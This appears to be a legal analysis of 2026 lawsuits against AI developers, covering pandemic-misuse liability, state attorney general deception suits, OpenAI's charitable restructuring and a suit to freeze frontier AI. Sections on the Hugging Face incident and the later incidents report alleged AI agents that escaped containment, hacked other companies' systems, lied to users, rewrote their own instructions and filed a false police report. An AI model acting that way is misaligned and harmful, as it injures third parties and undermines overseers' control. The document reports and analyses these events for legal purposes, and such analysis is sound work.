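But foreseeable harm does not always create a duty. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman said she had caught Covid from her husband after his employer carelessly exposed him to it. California's Supreme Court agreed that the infection was foreseeable but held that the employer owed her no duty, because the number of people who could sue would be enormous. An AI developer sued over an engineered pandemic would cite that case. The families could answer that the employer did not create Covid, whereas the developer allegedly helped someone start a pandemic. They could also argue that excusing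 a company because it harmed too many people would give it the least reason to prevent the worst disasters.

Causation would be much harder to prove. OpenAI responded in the Florida State case that the information was already public. That response would be stronger against the families of pandemic victims if the attacker was a trained scientist. The families would have to show what the model added. It might have corrected the attacker's mistakes or organized scattered facts, which is different from supplying a fact he could have found on a website. Transcripts could show where he was stuck and what got him past it.

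Experiments can help answer the general question. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 people attempted biology tasks, half with the internet alone and half with GPT-4 as well. The GPT-4 group did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. GPT-4 was far weaker than today's models, so we can infer little about them from the result. Even if a newer trial found a large average benefit, the victims' families would still have to prove specific causation, as in the suicide cases.

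The attacker might also have used several models. If each helped with a different step, each could be a substantial factor in the harm, and the families could sue all the developers. If only one helped and missing records make it impossible to tell which, the families might cite *Summers v. Tice* (1948). In that case, two hunters carelessly fired at the same time and one of them hit the plaintiff in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury. But both hunters had been careless, so the families would first have to prove that every developer they wanted to hold responsible had been careless too. That would be difficult without knowing what each model did.

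Downloadable models make this worse, because someone can run one on his own computer without leaving any record with the developer. The developer might also be small, foreign or bankrupt. OpenAI or Google could pay the damages from a school shooting, but a pandemic could cost more than either company is worth (see the section on proposals to change liability law).

### The objection that liability means surveillance

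Joshi's suit argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a plan for imminent harm, PBS reported. A company facing that kind of liability has a strong incentive to read more conversations and report more people. Novelists and people frightened by their own violent thoughts would come under scrutiny, and some would stop asking for help.

Suppose that a chatbot has 800 million users and that 80 of them, or one in ten million, are planning a killing. A detector that caught all 80 but wrongly flagged one in 10,000 innocent users would also flag about 80,000 innocent people, a thousand for every real plotter. Police could not investigate them all, and a visit from armed officers is dangerous to someone in a mental health crisis.

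Some evidence also suggests that duties to warn can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted laws based on *Tarasoff* and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate depends on how well Edwards separated the laws' effects from other influences on crime rates, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting saves lives.

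The plaintiffs' best reply is that the monitoring already exists. OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar without a court requiring it. In August 2025 it said publicly that human reviewers examined conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and that it might refer imminent threats to the police. A court could require the company to act sensibly on what its reviewers conclude without requiring it to read anything more. Federal law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, without requiring them to search for it.

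Under that compromise, however, a company could avoid the duty by closing its review team. *Tarasoff* covered dangers that a therapist recognized or should have recognized. A similar rule for AI developers would remove the incentive to avoid looking for threats, but it would also bring back the pressure to monitor all users.

To guard against catastrophic misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse the most dangerous requests and can check the identity and purpose of the few researchers who need answers to them. If courts treated those steps as reasonable care, developers would have to intrude on ordinary conversations far less than under a general duty to detect violent users. But the same steps would do little in the shooting cases, because a question about a gun or a crowded building usually has an innocent explanation.

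## State attorneys general: deception suits and OpenAI's charitable mission

A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can sue an AI developer without first finding an injured client. When Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, the plaintiff was the attorney general's office, which did not claim that ChatGPT had hurt anyone who worked there. Ten more states had sued OpenAI by mid-November. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have power over OpenAI under charity law, because the company began as a nonprofit.

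### Why a state needs no injury

Every state has a consumer protection statute that bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. Because the legislature authorizes the attorney general to enforce the statute for the public, a violation is enough to sue. Florida's statute also lets the attorney general sue a company that is "likely to violate" it, so a judge can act before anyone is hurt. These cases usually stay in state court, where Article III does not apply. A company cannot move one to federal court merely because it is based in another state, since a state is not a citizen of any state. The Florida Attorney General also disclaimed any federal claim, which would have been another ground for moving the case to federal court.

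Governments can also win injunctions more easily. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's Supreme Court held that when a government sues to stop violations of a statute that provides for injunctions, and shows that it will probably win, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

Civil penalties go to the state, which does not have to prove what anyone lost. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. A million violations could cost $10 billion, though judges have wide discretion in counting violations and seldom impose anything near the maximum.

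An attorney general can also demand documents before suing, whereas a private plaintiff normally has to survive a motion to dismiss first. In August 2026 Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI about its AI agents' hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state was investigating whether OpenAI had violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

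This route's weakness is that outsiders cannot make an attorney general act. EDF got a court to order the Secretary of Agriculture to decide about DDT, but courts almost never order a prosecutor to bring a case. Most attorneys general are elected. Most also lack the staff for a case this large, so they hire private firms. Florida's complaint lists three lawyers from the firm Keller Postman. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Blankinship, recommended hiring a firm and paying it a share of any award. A firm paid this way earns more from a large award than from an order to test models longer.

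### Florida's complaint

Florida brought ten claims, four of them under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant on every claim except fraud. Florida alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o.

The statements that Florida calls deceptive vary a lot in quality. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and described safety as core to its mission. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm without mentioning that ChatGPT can be wrong. Florida also argues that the word "I" in ChatGPT's replies falsely suggests a human being, and that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT is adequately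 tested for safety.

The statement about teenagers is the easiest to attack because it is specific and addressed to parents, and a jury can compare it with what happened to Adam Raine. But Florida overreaches when it alleges that the free version has no age "gatekeeping", because OpenAI had already begun estimating users' ages.

The complaint discusses catastrophic risk at length, but the orders it seeks are much more modest. Florida quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and argues in its defective design claim that OpenAI released ChatGPT despite knowing of dangers that included human extinction. It asks the court to stop OpenAI from violating the statute or misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and to require parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13. It does not ask for any particular change to how OpenAI tests its models.

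OpenAI did not immediately comment on the suit but had denied wrongdoing in similar cases, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Florida is also criminally investigating ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in the Florida State University shooting.

### The eight-state action

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, and all eight states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Those seven sued even though a Republican president has been trying to stop states from regulating AI.

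The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as saying the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. She said attorneys general "refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

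These suits focus more on catastrophic risk than Florida's does. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Like Florida, the states argue that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing.

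Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that, besides penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would directly govern a practice linked to catastrophic risk, but it would be very hard to get. The judge would have to explain how the restriction remedies the deception of consumers in a state such as Idaho, and what evidence of alignment would be enough when researchers have no agreed test. A state court also has a weaker claim to control what a company trains in California than what it sells locally.

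A settlement could achieve more than a judgment, because a company that has accepted an expensive restriction has a good reason to want its rivals restricted too. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. The Associated Press reported that Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

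OpenAI is already making that argument. In its reply to the eight states, it said that its protections for young users are better than many competitors' and that it wants industry-wide policies. It also said that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the Hugging Face incident.

Texas sued nine days later, also under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. By early December no court appeared to have decided whether any of the states' claims was valid. The number of cases itself puts pressure on OpenAI. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI litigation, unofficially counted about 80 injury and state suits against the company in the United States in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. A company doing that must tell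 investors about significant government investigations, as the legal blogger theinnovationattorney notes in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

A company that publishes a safety policy usually has no contract with the public to follow it, but consumer protection law makes the policy enforceable by treating it as advertising. Florida defines a deceptive act as a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably to her detriment. The state compares what the company said with what it did and argues that the difference would matter to customers, but it does not have to find a customer who read the policy.

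The Federal Trade Commission built most of American online privacy enforcement this way. Few websites in the 1990s were legally required to publish a privacy policy, but from 1998 the Commission treated breaking one as deception. Facebook's broken privacy promises led to a federal order in 2012. After Facebook violated the order, it had to pay $5 billion, create a privacy committee on its board and accept an outside assessor. A broken safety promise could lead to similar oversight of how a developer tests its models.

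A developer might object that its testing policies describe how it works, not what it sells. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the best answer to this objection in California. An activist sued Nike, alleging that it had falsely claimed in press releases and letters that workers in the Asian factories making its shoes were treated well. California's Supreme Court held 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech because Nike made them to protect its sales. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without a decision, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. The same reasoning could cover a developer's statements about its testing, since buyers can also care whether it keeps dangerous models contained.

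### Promises about catastrophic risk

In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had then secured on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Florida's Attorney General alleges in the state's complaint, relying on a New Yorker article, that the team responsible for this work received only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest and worst chips, before OpenAI dissolved it.

Florida would have difficulty proving that this promise deceived consumers. The promise covered four years, and OpenAI closed the team after less than one. But a company can abandon a plan without having lied about it, so Florida would have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep the promise or kept advertising it after giving up. Also, few people who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as finding recipes chose it because of the promise. Florida seems to recognize the problem, because it mentions the promise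 only as background and leaves the 20% out of its list of deceptive statements.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on testing for catastrophic risks, is more promising because it describes specific evaluations. Florida, like the Raines, alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's tests. But if OpenAI still carried out every evaluation the framework described, Florida could only argue that the word "adequate" was false, and courts often dismiss such vague praise as sales talk.

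California has a better case. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that OpenAI actually left safeguards off experimental models, for weeks missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the two-and-a-half-day attack from Hugging Face. It also accuses OpenAI of violating its internal policies.

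These alleged statements describe what OpenAI was already doing, so evidence can show whether they were true, and the harm has already happened. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI replied that every major lab has identified the same challenge, that California was singling it out, and that it had since strengthened safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point is a weak defence to deception, since a company can mislead people about a problem its competitors share.

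Bonta says OpenAI responded to his investigative subpoena mostly with public material and redacted messages. But the company also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number no private plaintiff had obtained.

Even a complete win on deception might not make testing safer, because OpenAI could comply by disclosing that its models sometimes escape and then continue testing as before. To change the testing, California needs its claims that the conduct was unfair or a public nuisance, neither of which depends on a promise. The nuisance claim is riskier. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta can answer that he is suing over an attack on someone else's computers, which is closer to pollution than to a sale.

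Other attorneys general had asked for a halt before anyone sued. The Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman on August 3 that OpenAI's failure to ensure safety posed an "imminent risk". They told OpenAI to stop every test that had led to the hack until it could show it could run such tests responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The letter was not binding, but attorneys general, unlike an advocacy group, could follow it with a subpoena, as Alabama did 18 days later.

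### Does this punish companies for promising?

An attorney general has far fewer statements to cite against a developer that publishes no safety policy. If the company that has published the most about safety is sued first, its lawyers will tell it to replace specific numbers with general statements such as "we take safety seriously", and its competitors will learn from that. A company can also make its commitments conditional. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

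SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which state attorneys general enforce, partly answer the objection by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework. Those developers can no longer stay silent, though they can still publish a weak framework. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Omissions can be deceptive too, so a company that hides a serious danger in a product it sells could face a deception suit even if it promised nothing. Business customers may also insist on written commitments before they give an AI agent access to their systems.

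None of this protects voluntary promises that go beyond the legal minimum. No statute requires a developer to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety, and after these suits a careful general counsel would be unlikely to let a company publish such a figure. The objection is right about those promises, but it is a weak reason to let companies misstate the safeguards they have now, because a false assurance can be worse than none. Hugging Face, for example, might have taken more precautions if it had known how often OpenAI's agents got out.

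### OpenAI's charitable mission

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. A charity has no owners and holds its assets for its stated purpose. Because the public is the beneficiary, the law relies mainly on the state attorney general to protect that purpose. Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California's because OpenAI operated and held assets there.

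OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, with a limit on investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The plan would have removed the limit on returns and the nonprofit's control. According to the Florida Attorney General, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on lifting the limit by early 2026. OpenAI therefore needed quick assurance that two state officials would not object. EDF had similar leverage over DDT because companies could not sell it without government registration.

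A coalition of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic leaders sent Bonta a 29-page petition asking him to investigate OpenAI. They accused it of abandoning its charitable obligations and letting private interests, particularly Microsoft, profit from a public good, according to techyes' *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had asked him in 2024 to consider dissolving OpenAI's nonprofit and giving its assets to a new charity. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, academics and others urged both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. One organizer was Tyler Whitmer of the nonprofit LASST, whom Platkin LLP lists among the lawyers in the November 2026 suit.

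OpenAI gave up the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general. On October 28 they allowed the restructuring to go ahead on conditions that included these:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
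- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director also had to be independent of that board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

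The attorneys general secured the committee's power to stop a release by negotiating, without a trial or an injured plaintiff. No suit against an AI developer has produced anything as relevant to catastrophic risk. The agreement binds OpenAI, as Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported, but the groups that campaigned for it cannot enforce it. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves.

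The Hugging Face hack happened during testing, and a committee that can block a release may be unable to stop a model that escapes before anyone proposes to release it. When Bonta sued in November, he named the Foundation as a defendant but based his claims on the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance, not a breach of the agreement.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, tried to enforce the charitable purpose himself. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California, alleging, among other things, that they had taken his money for a charity and used it to build a business. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. By January 2026 he was seeking up to $134 billion.

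Musk first had to show that he was entitled to sue. To keep charities from spending much of their money on lawyers, California law limits suits to enforce a charity's purpose mainly to the attorney general, people the attorney general authorizes, the charity's own directors, officers and members, and people with a contractual or property interest in its assets. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he relied on his donations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join his suit.

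Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in March 2025. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's dealings with the founders had created a trust he could enforce, but she thought the public would suffer irreparable harm if a charity's money paid for its conversion into a business. In January 2026 she sent the case to a jury and rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk could not sue because he had given some of the money through intermediaries.

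These rulings help donors who can prove they gave money on particular conditions, but not a safety group that never donated to OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers was also applying California law as a federal trial judge, so her view does not bind the state's courts.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted it. He had three years from when he knew or should have known of the alleged breach, so he had to show that he had no reason to know before August 2021. OpenAI had publicly created its for-profit arm in 2019, and the founders had discussed the idea with him in 2017. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, and no appeals court appears to have ruled. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, which is another reason the state is a better plaintiff than a donor.

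The trial still brought out evidence that other plaintiffs could use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read aloud from a diary in which he had written in 2017 about switching to a for-profit. A former director, Tasha McCauley, described a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman. The Florida Attorney General quoted both in the June 1 complaint.

### Companies that were never charities

Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI began as businesses, so they have no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. If one of them abandoned its stated mission, the state could sue over deceptive statements but could not demand a safety committee as a condition of a restructuring.

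Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's for-profit arm has been since 2025. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose. Once the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. An advocacy group could afford $2 million in shares, but not 2% of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI lists its shares, a few sympathetic investors could bring a suit that Hunt could not.

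The shareholders would probably lose the suit. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some sensible person could approve. A board that considered the risks and chose to release a model anyway would usually pass that test. The shareholders would have a much better case if they could show that the board never looked at the risks.

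## The November 2026 suit to halt frontier AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing models more capable than those they already had. *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* avoids several of the weaknesses that caused Hunt's suit to fail. The groups went to a state court, sued five developers together, and relied on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets an organisation sue if the practice it opposes has cost it money.

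### The plaintiffs and their lawyers

Public Citizen is a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI warns the public about advanced AI. The lead plaintiff, Irreplaceable Education Fund, works to hold technology companies accountable, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

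The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general from 2022 to 2026. His new firm also represents 35 newspaper publishers in a copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Platkin firm joins the AI copyright lawsuits in representing newspapers*, 2026). In another of his cases, Rita Chesterton says ChatGPT drew her into a severe mental health crisis in July 2025 (NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*).

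Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is working with him. *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes it as the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of AI. LASST's head, Tyler Whitmer, spent more than 15 years at the commercial law firm Quinn Emanuel.

LASST had previously worked mostly on other people's cases. It helped write a brief that the policy group Encode filed in Musk's suit against OpenAI, and it recruited virologists and epidemiologists to sign briefs in litigation over the origins of Covid. It also found in corporate filings that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation, contrary to what xAI had told at least one court. Unlike EDF, whose scientists collected much of the evidence about DDT themselves, LASST's lawyers have to find scientists to work with, and the AI companies hold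 much of the evidence they need.

### What the Unfair Competition Law forbids

A plaintiff under the UCL has to prove only that a business practice is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, not all three. Hetzscholdt (2026) writes in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the 63-page complaint, that the groups rely mainly on the first two.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, including many that private parties cannot enforce directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), California's Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, even though only prosecutors could enforce the criminal statute against such sales.

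The groups borrow public nuisance law. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). These accusations closely follow the California Civil Code's definition of a nuisance. By suing under the UCL, the groups may avoid showing the special injury that private plaintiffs normally need in public nuisance cases, though the companies will probably object that this evades the requirement.

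California's courts have been more willing than Oklahoma's to apply nuisance law to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But government lawyers brought that case, and the paint was already poisoning children.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

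- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- building AI that is as intelligent as people, or far more so (superintelligence)
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to keep under control

Of the conduct on the list, only the hacking plainly resembles an existing crime. But California's computer crime statute punishes people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission, and a developer can answer that it did not know what its agents were doing. The more independently a model acts, the harder it is to prove that its developer broke such a law. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so for most of the list the groups must persuade a judge that the development itself is a nuisance or unfair.

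A violation of SB 53 could also count as unlawful under the UCL. Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties, but a UCL plaintiff asks for an injunction instead. A judge who accepted this argument could order a developer to follow its own safety framework. Such an order would be much narrower than a freeze and much easier to grant, but breaking a safety framework is not among the five practices.

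California's courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Some weigh its harm against its usefulness. Others require the plaintiff to tie the unfairness to a policy already declared in a statute, a regulation or the constitution. Still others use the Federal Trade Commission's test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes consumers a substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The first test suits the groups best, because a large enough danger can outweigh great usefulness. But it would require one judge to compare a risk of human extinction with everything AI might do for medicine or science.

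A single judge would decide the case, because California's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that UCL cases have no jury. The judge can grant an injunction, or restitution of money that the defendant took from the plaintiff, but not damages. The groups want only an injunction. The statute's wording helps them somewhat, since it covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, which lets a judge act before the practice begins.

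### Staff time as lost money

Until 2004 anyone could sue under the UCL, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which added the requirement of lost money or property.

An advocacy group seldom loses money to a company it criticizes. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court unanimously held that diverting staff time from other work to oppose a company's practice could count as losing money. The staff of a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours advising members and opposing an insurer's policy of penalizing doctors who referred patients outside its network. Under the ruling, the organization must already have had a genuine mission that the practice threatens, and it cannot count what it spends on preparing to sue.

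All four groups allege that each company's advancing models forced them to divert resources from other planned work. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) mentions such a shift at Irreplaceable.

Their positions differ in strength. Public Citizen was protecting consumers decades before large language models existed, so it should be able to name work it gave up. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about AI, and the companies can argue that it would have spent its money on that anyway. The case can continue even if only one of the four qualifies.

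The companies can also point out that Aetna had already applied its policy to the association's members, while the groups are spending money on a predicted catastrophe. The groups can reply that by November they were also dealing with hacks that had already happened.

A federal court would almost certainly reject this theory. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court let a fair-housing group sue a landlord whose staff had lied to a Black tester about vacant flats, because the lies disrupted the group's housing counselling. Many organisations later cited *Havens* to claim standing whenever they diverted money to oppose a policy or practice. In the mifepristone case, the Court called *Havens* unusual and refused to extend it, reasoning that otherwise any group could sue over any policy it had spent money opposing.

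The *Aetna* court had drawn partly on those older federal cases, so the companies may eventually ask California's Supreme Court to reconsider. A trial judge in San Francisco has to follow *Aetna* in the meantime.

### The companies' warnings

The groups quote the defendants at length. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A Google DeepMind paper warned of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". According to Platkin LLP, Anthropic told prospective investors in the week of the suit that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

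Such statements set this case apart from earlier attempts to stop a feared technology. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it created a black hole. The physicists building it considered the danger negligible, and in 2010 the Ninth Circuit rejected the suit as speculative. AI developers cannot easily call their own leaders' warnings baseless. The warnings also help prove that the companies knew of the danger, and such knowledge mattered in the lead paint case.

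But they do not measure the danger of any particular model. Amodei's figure covers everything that anyone might do with AI over many years, so a judge could not use it to work out how much of the risk would come from Anthropic's next model, or how much an injunction would remove. These companies also give the warnings about misuse and loss of control as reasons for doing safety research, which they would say they do best on the most capable models.

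### The 2026 incidents

The other main evidence is what AI agents did in 2026, beginning with the Hugging Face hack in July. Other agents allegedly got into an Australian government healthcare database, tried to get into a University of New Mexico digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall on Georgia's vote counts. According to Platkin LLP, developers were by then investigating thousands of possible incidents.

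Hetzscholdt considers the July incident the most important example. OpenAI acknowledged it, Hugging Face published its own findings, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated parts of it.

These incidents supply much of what Hunt lacked, because they had already happened, had identifiable victims, and involved a loss of control by the developer. None of the four groups was a victim, but under the UCL the plaintiff's loss can differ from the harm that makes the practice unlawful. The groups can therefore cite Hugging Face's injury as the harm and their own payroll costs as the loss.

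The incidents support a much narrower order than the one the groups want. They are evidence that two companies failed to contain and watch their agents, which a judge could address by requiring better containment. Nobody died, and the incidents do not prove that every more capable model would be uncontrollable. Hetzscholdt objects that the groups treat an incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them, although people use aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can predict perfectly. The groups can reply that a regulator certifies each airliner design before it carries passengers, and that nobody does this for frontier models.

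### Proof against each company

All the incidents above involved OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX can argue that a judge should not stop their work over computer break-ins by a competitor's agents. In the lead paint case, the trial judge cleared two other manufacturers because the evidence did not show that they had knowingly promoted the paint for homes.

The groups would probably answer that several developers were investigating similar events, and that discovery would reveal whose agents were responsible. They can also argue that all five companies are pursuing the same kind of system without a reliable way to control it. That argument works only if the judge accepts that developing such a system is a nuisance before it harms anyone. If she requires an actual intrusion, the case could shrink to two companies.

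The companies can raise a related defence based on SB 53. California's legislature knew about catastrophic risk when it passed that law, and it chose to make developers publish their safety plans rather than stop work. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that judges cannot use the UCL to condemn what the legislature has permitted. But the court distinguished permitting an activity from not banning it. SB 53 requires developers to report on their models but does not declare it lawful to release a dangerous one, so the groups have the stronger argument.

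### The two orders

According to EconoTimes, the groups want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most capable ones on the day of the filing. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research on more capable AI.

The groups do not appear to have asked for a preliminary injunction. One obstacle is the bond California requires from a plaintiff who obtains one, to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Anthropic was about to sell up to $64 billion in shares when the groups sued, EconoTimes reported, and no advocacy group could cover what a freeze might cost such a company. California exempts government plaintiffs from the bond, which gives its attorney general another advantage in his own suit against OpenAI.

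Without an early order, the case could take years, and the limit would still be set at the level of the systems of November 12, 2026. If the groups won in 2029, the companies would have to withdraw every better model they had released in the meantime, which would be far more disruptive than a pause in 2026. The companies might also delay the withdrawal by appealing, because in California an appeal automatically suspends an order to undo something, but generally not an order to refrain from doing it.

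### What "more capable" means

A judge can punish a company for contempt only if the order made clear what the company could not do. One model may be better than another at programming but worse at translation. A company can make an existing model more useful by giving it better tools, without new training.

The starting point is unclear too. Developers have unreleased models, so the judge would need confidential evidence to learn what each company's best system was in November 2026. If the order measures each company against its own best system, a company that was behind on that date would have to stay behind.

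The order on autonomous research has a similar problem. Engineers already use AI to write code for new models. If an AI system proposes every experiment and an engineer approves each one, it is unclear who is directing the research.

The groups can answer that a judge can work out the details after hearing experts. The judge could replace "more capable" with a limit on the computing power used in training, or with a fixed set of tests, and appoint a monitor to check compliance. Computing power is easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount.

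*People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997) gives the groups some support. San Jose had obtained a court order that barred alleged gang members from standing, sitting or walking together in one neighbourhood. California's Supreme Court upheld those terms as clear enough, and held that a judge ending a public nuisance may forbid acts that are not crimes.

A halt is also possible in practice. In September 2026, Florida asked the judge in its own case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal. It resumed on October 1. Florida's motion, which was still pending in mid-November, is easier to defend than a freeze because it would let OpenAI continue under outside oversight.

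### Whether a judge should decide this

California judges may decline to hear a UCL case that would require them to settle complicated policy questions. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court refused to decide whether an insurer's way of paying for care was unfair, because doing so would have drawn the courts into regulating health care finance. The AI companies can argue that a freeze on AI would draw the courts much further into policymaking.

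They can add that other authorities are already acting. Bot Mutiny reported that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and that the European Union's AI Office also sent the companies questions. Democrats had just won control of Congress and wanted to regulate AI, according to ABC News.

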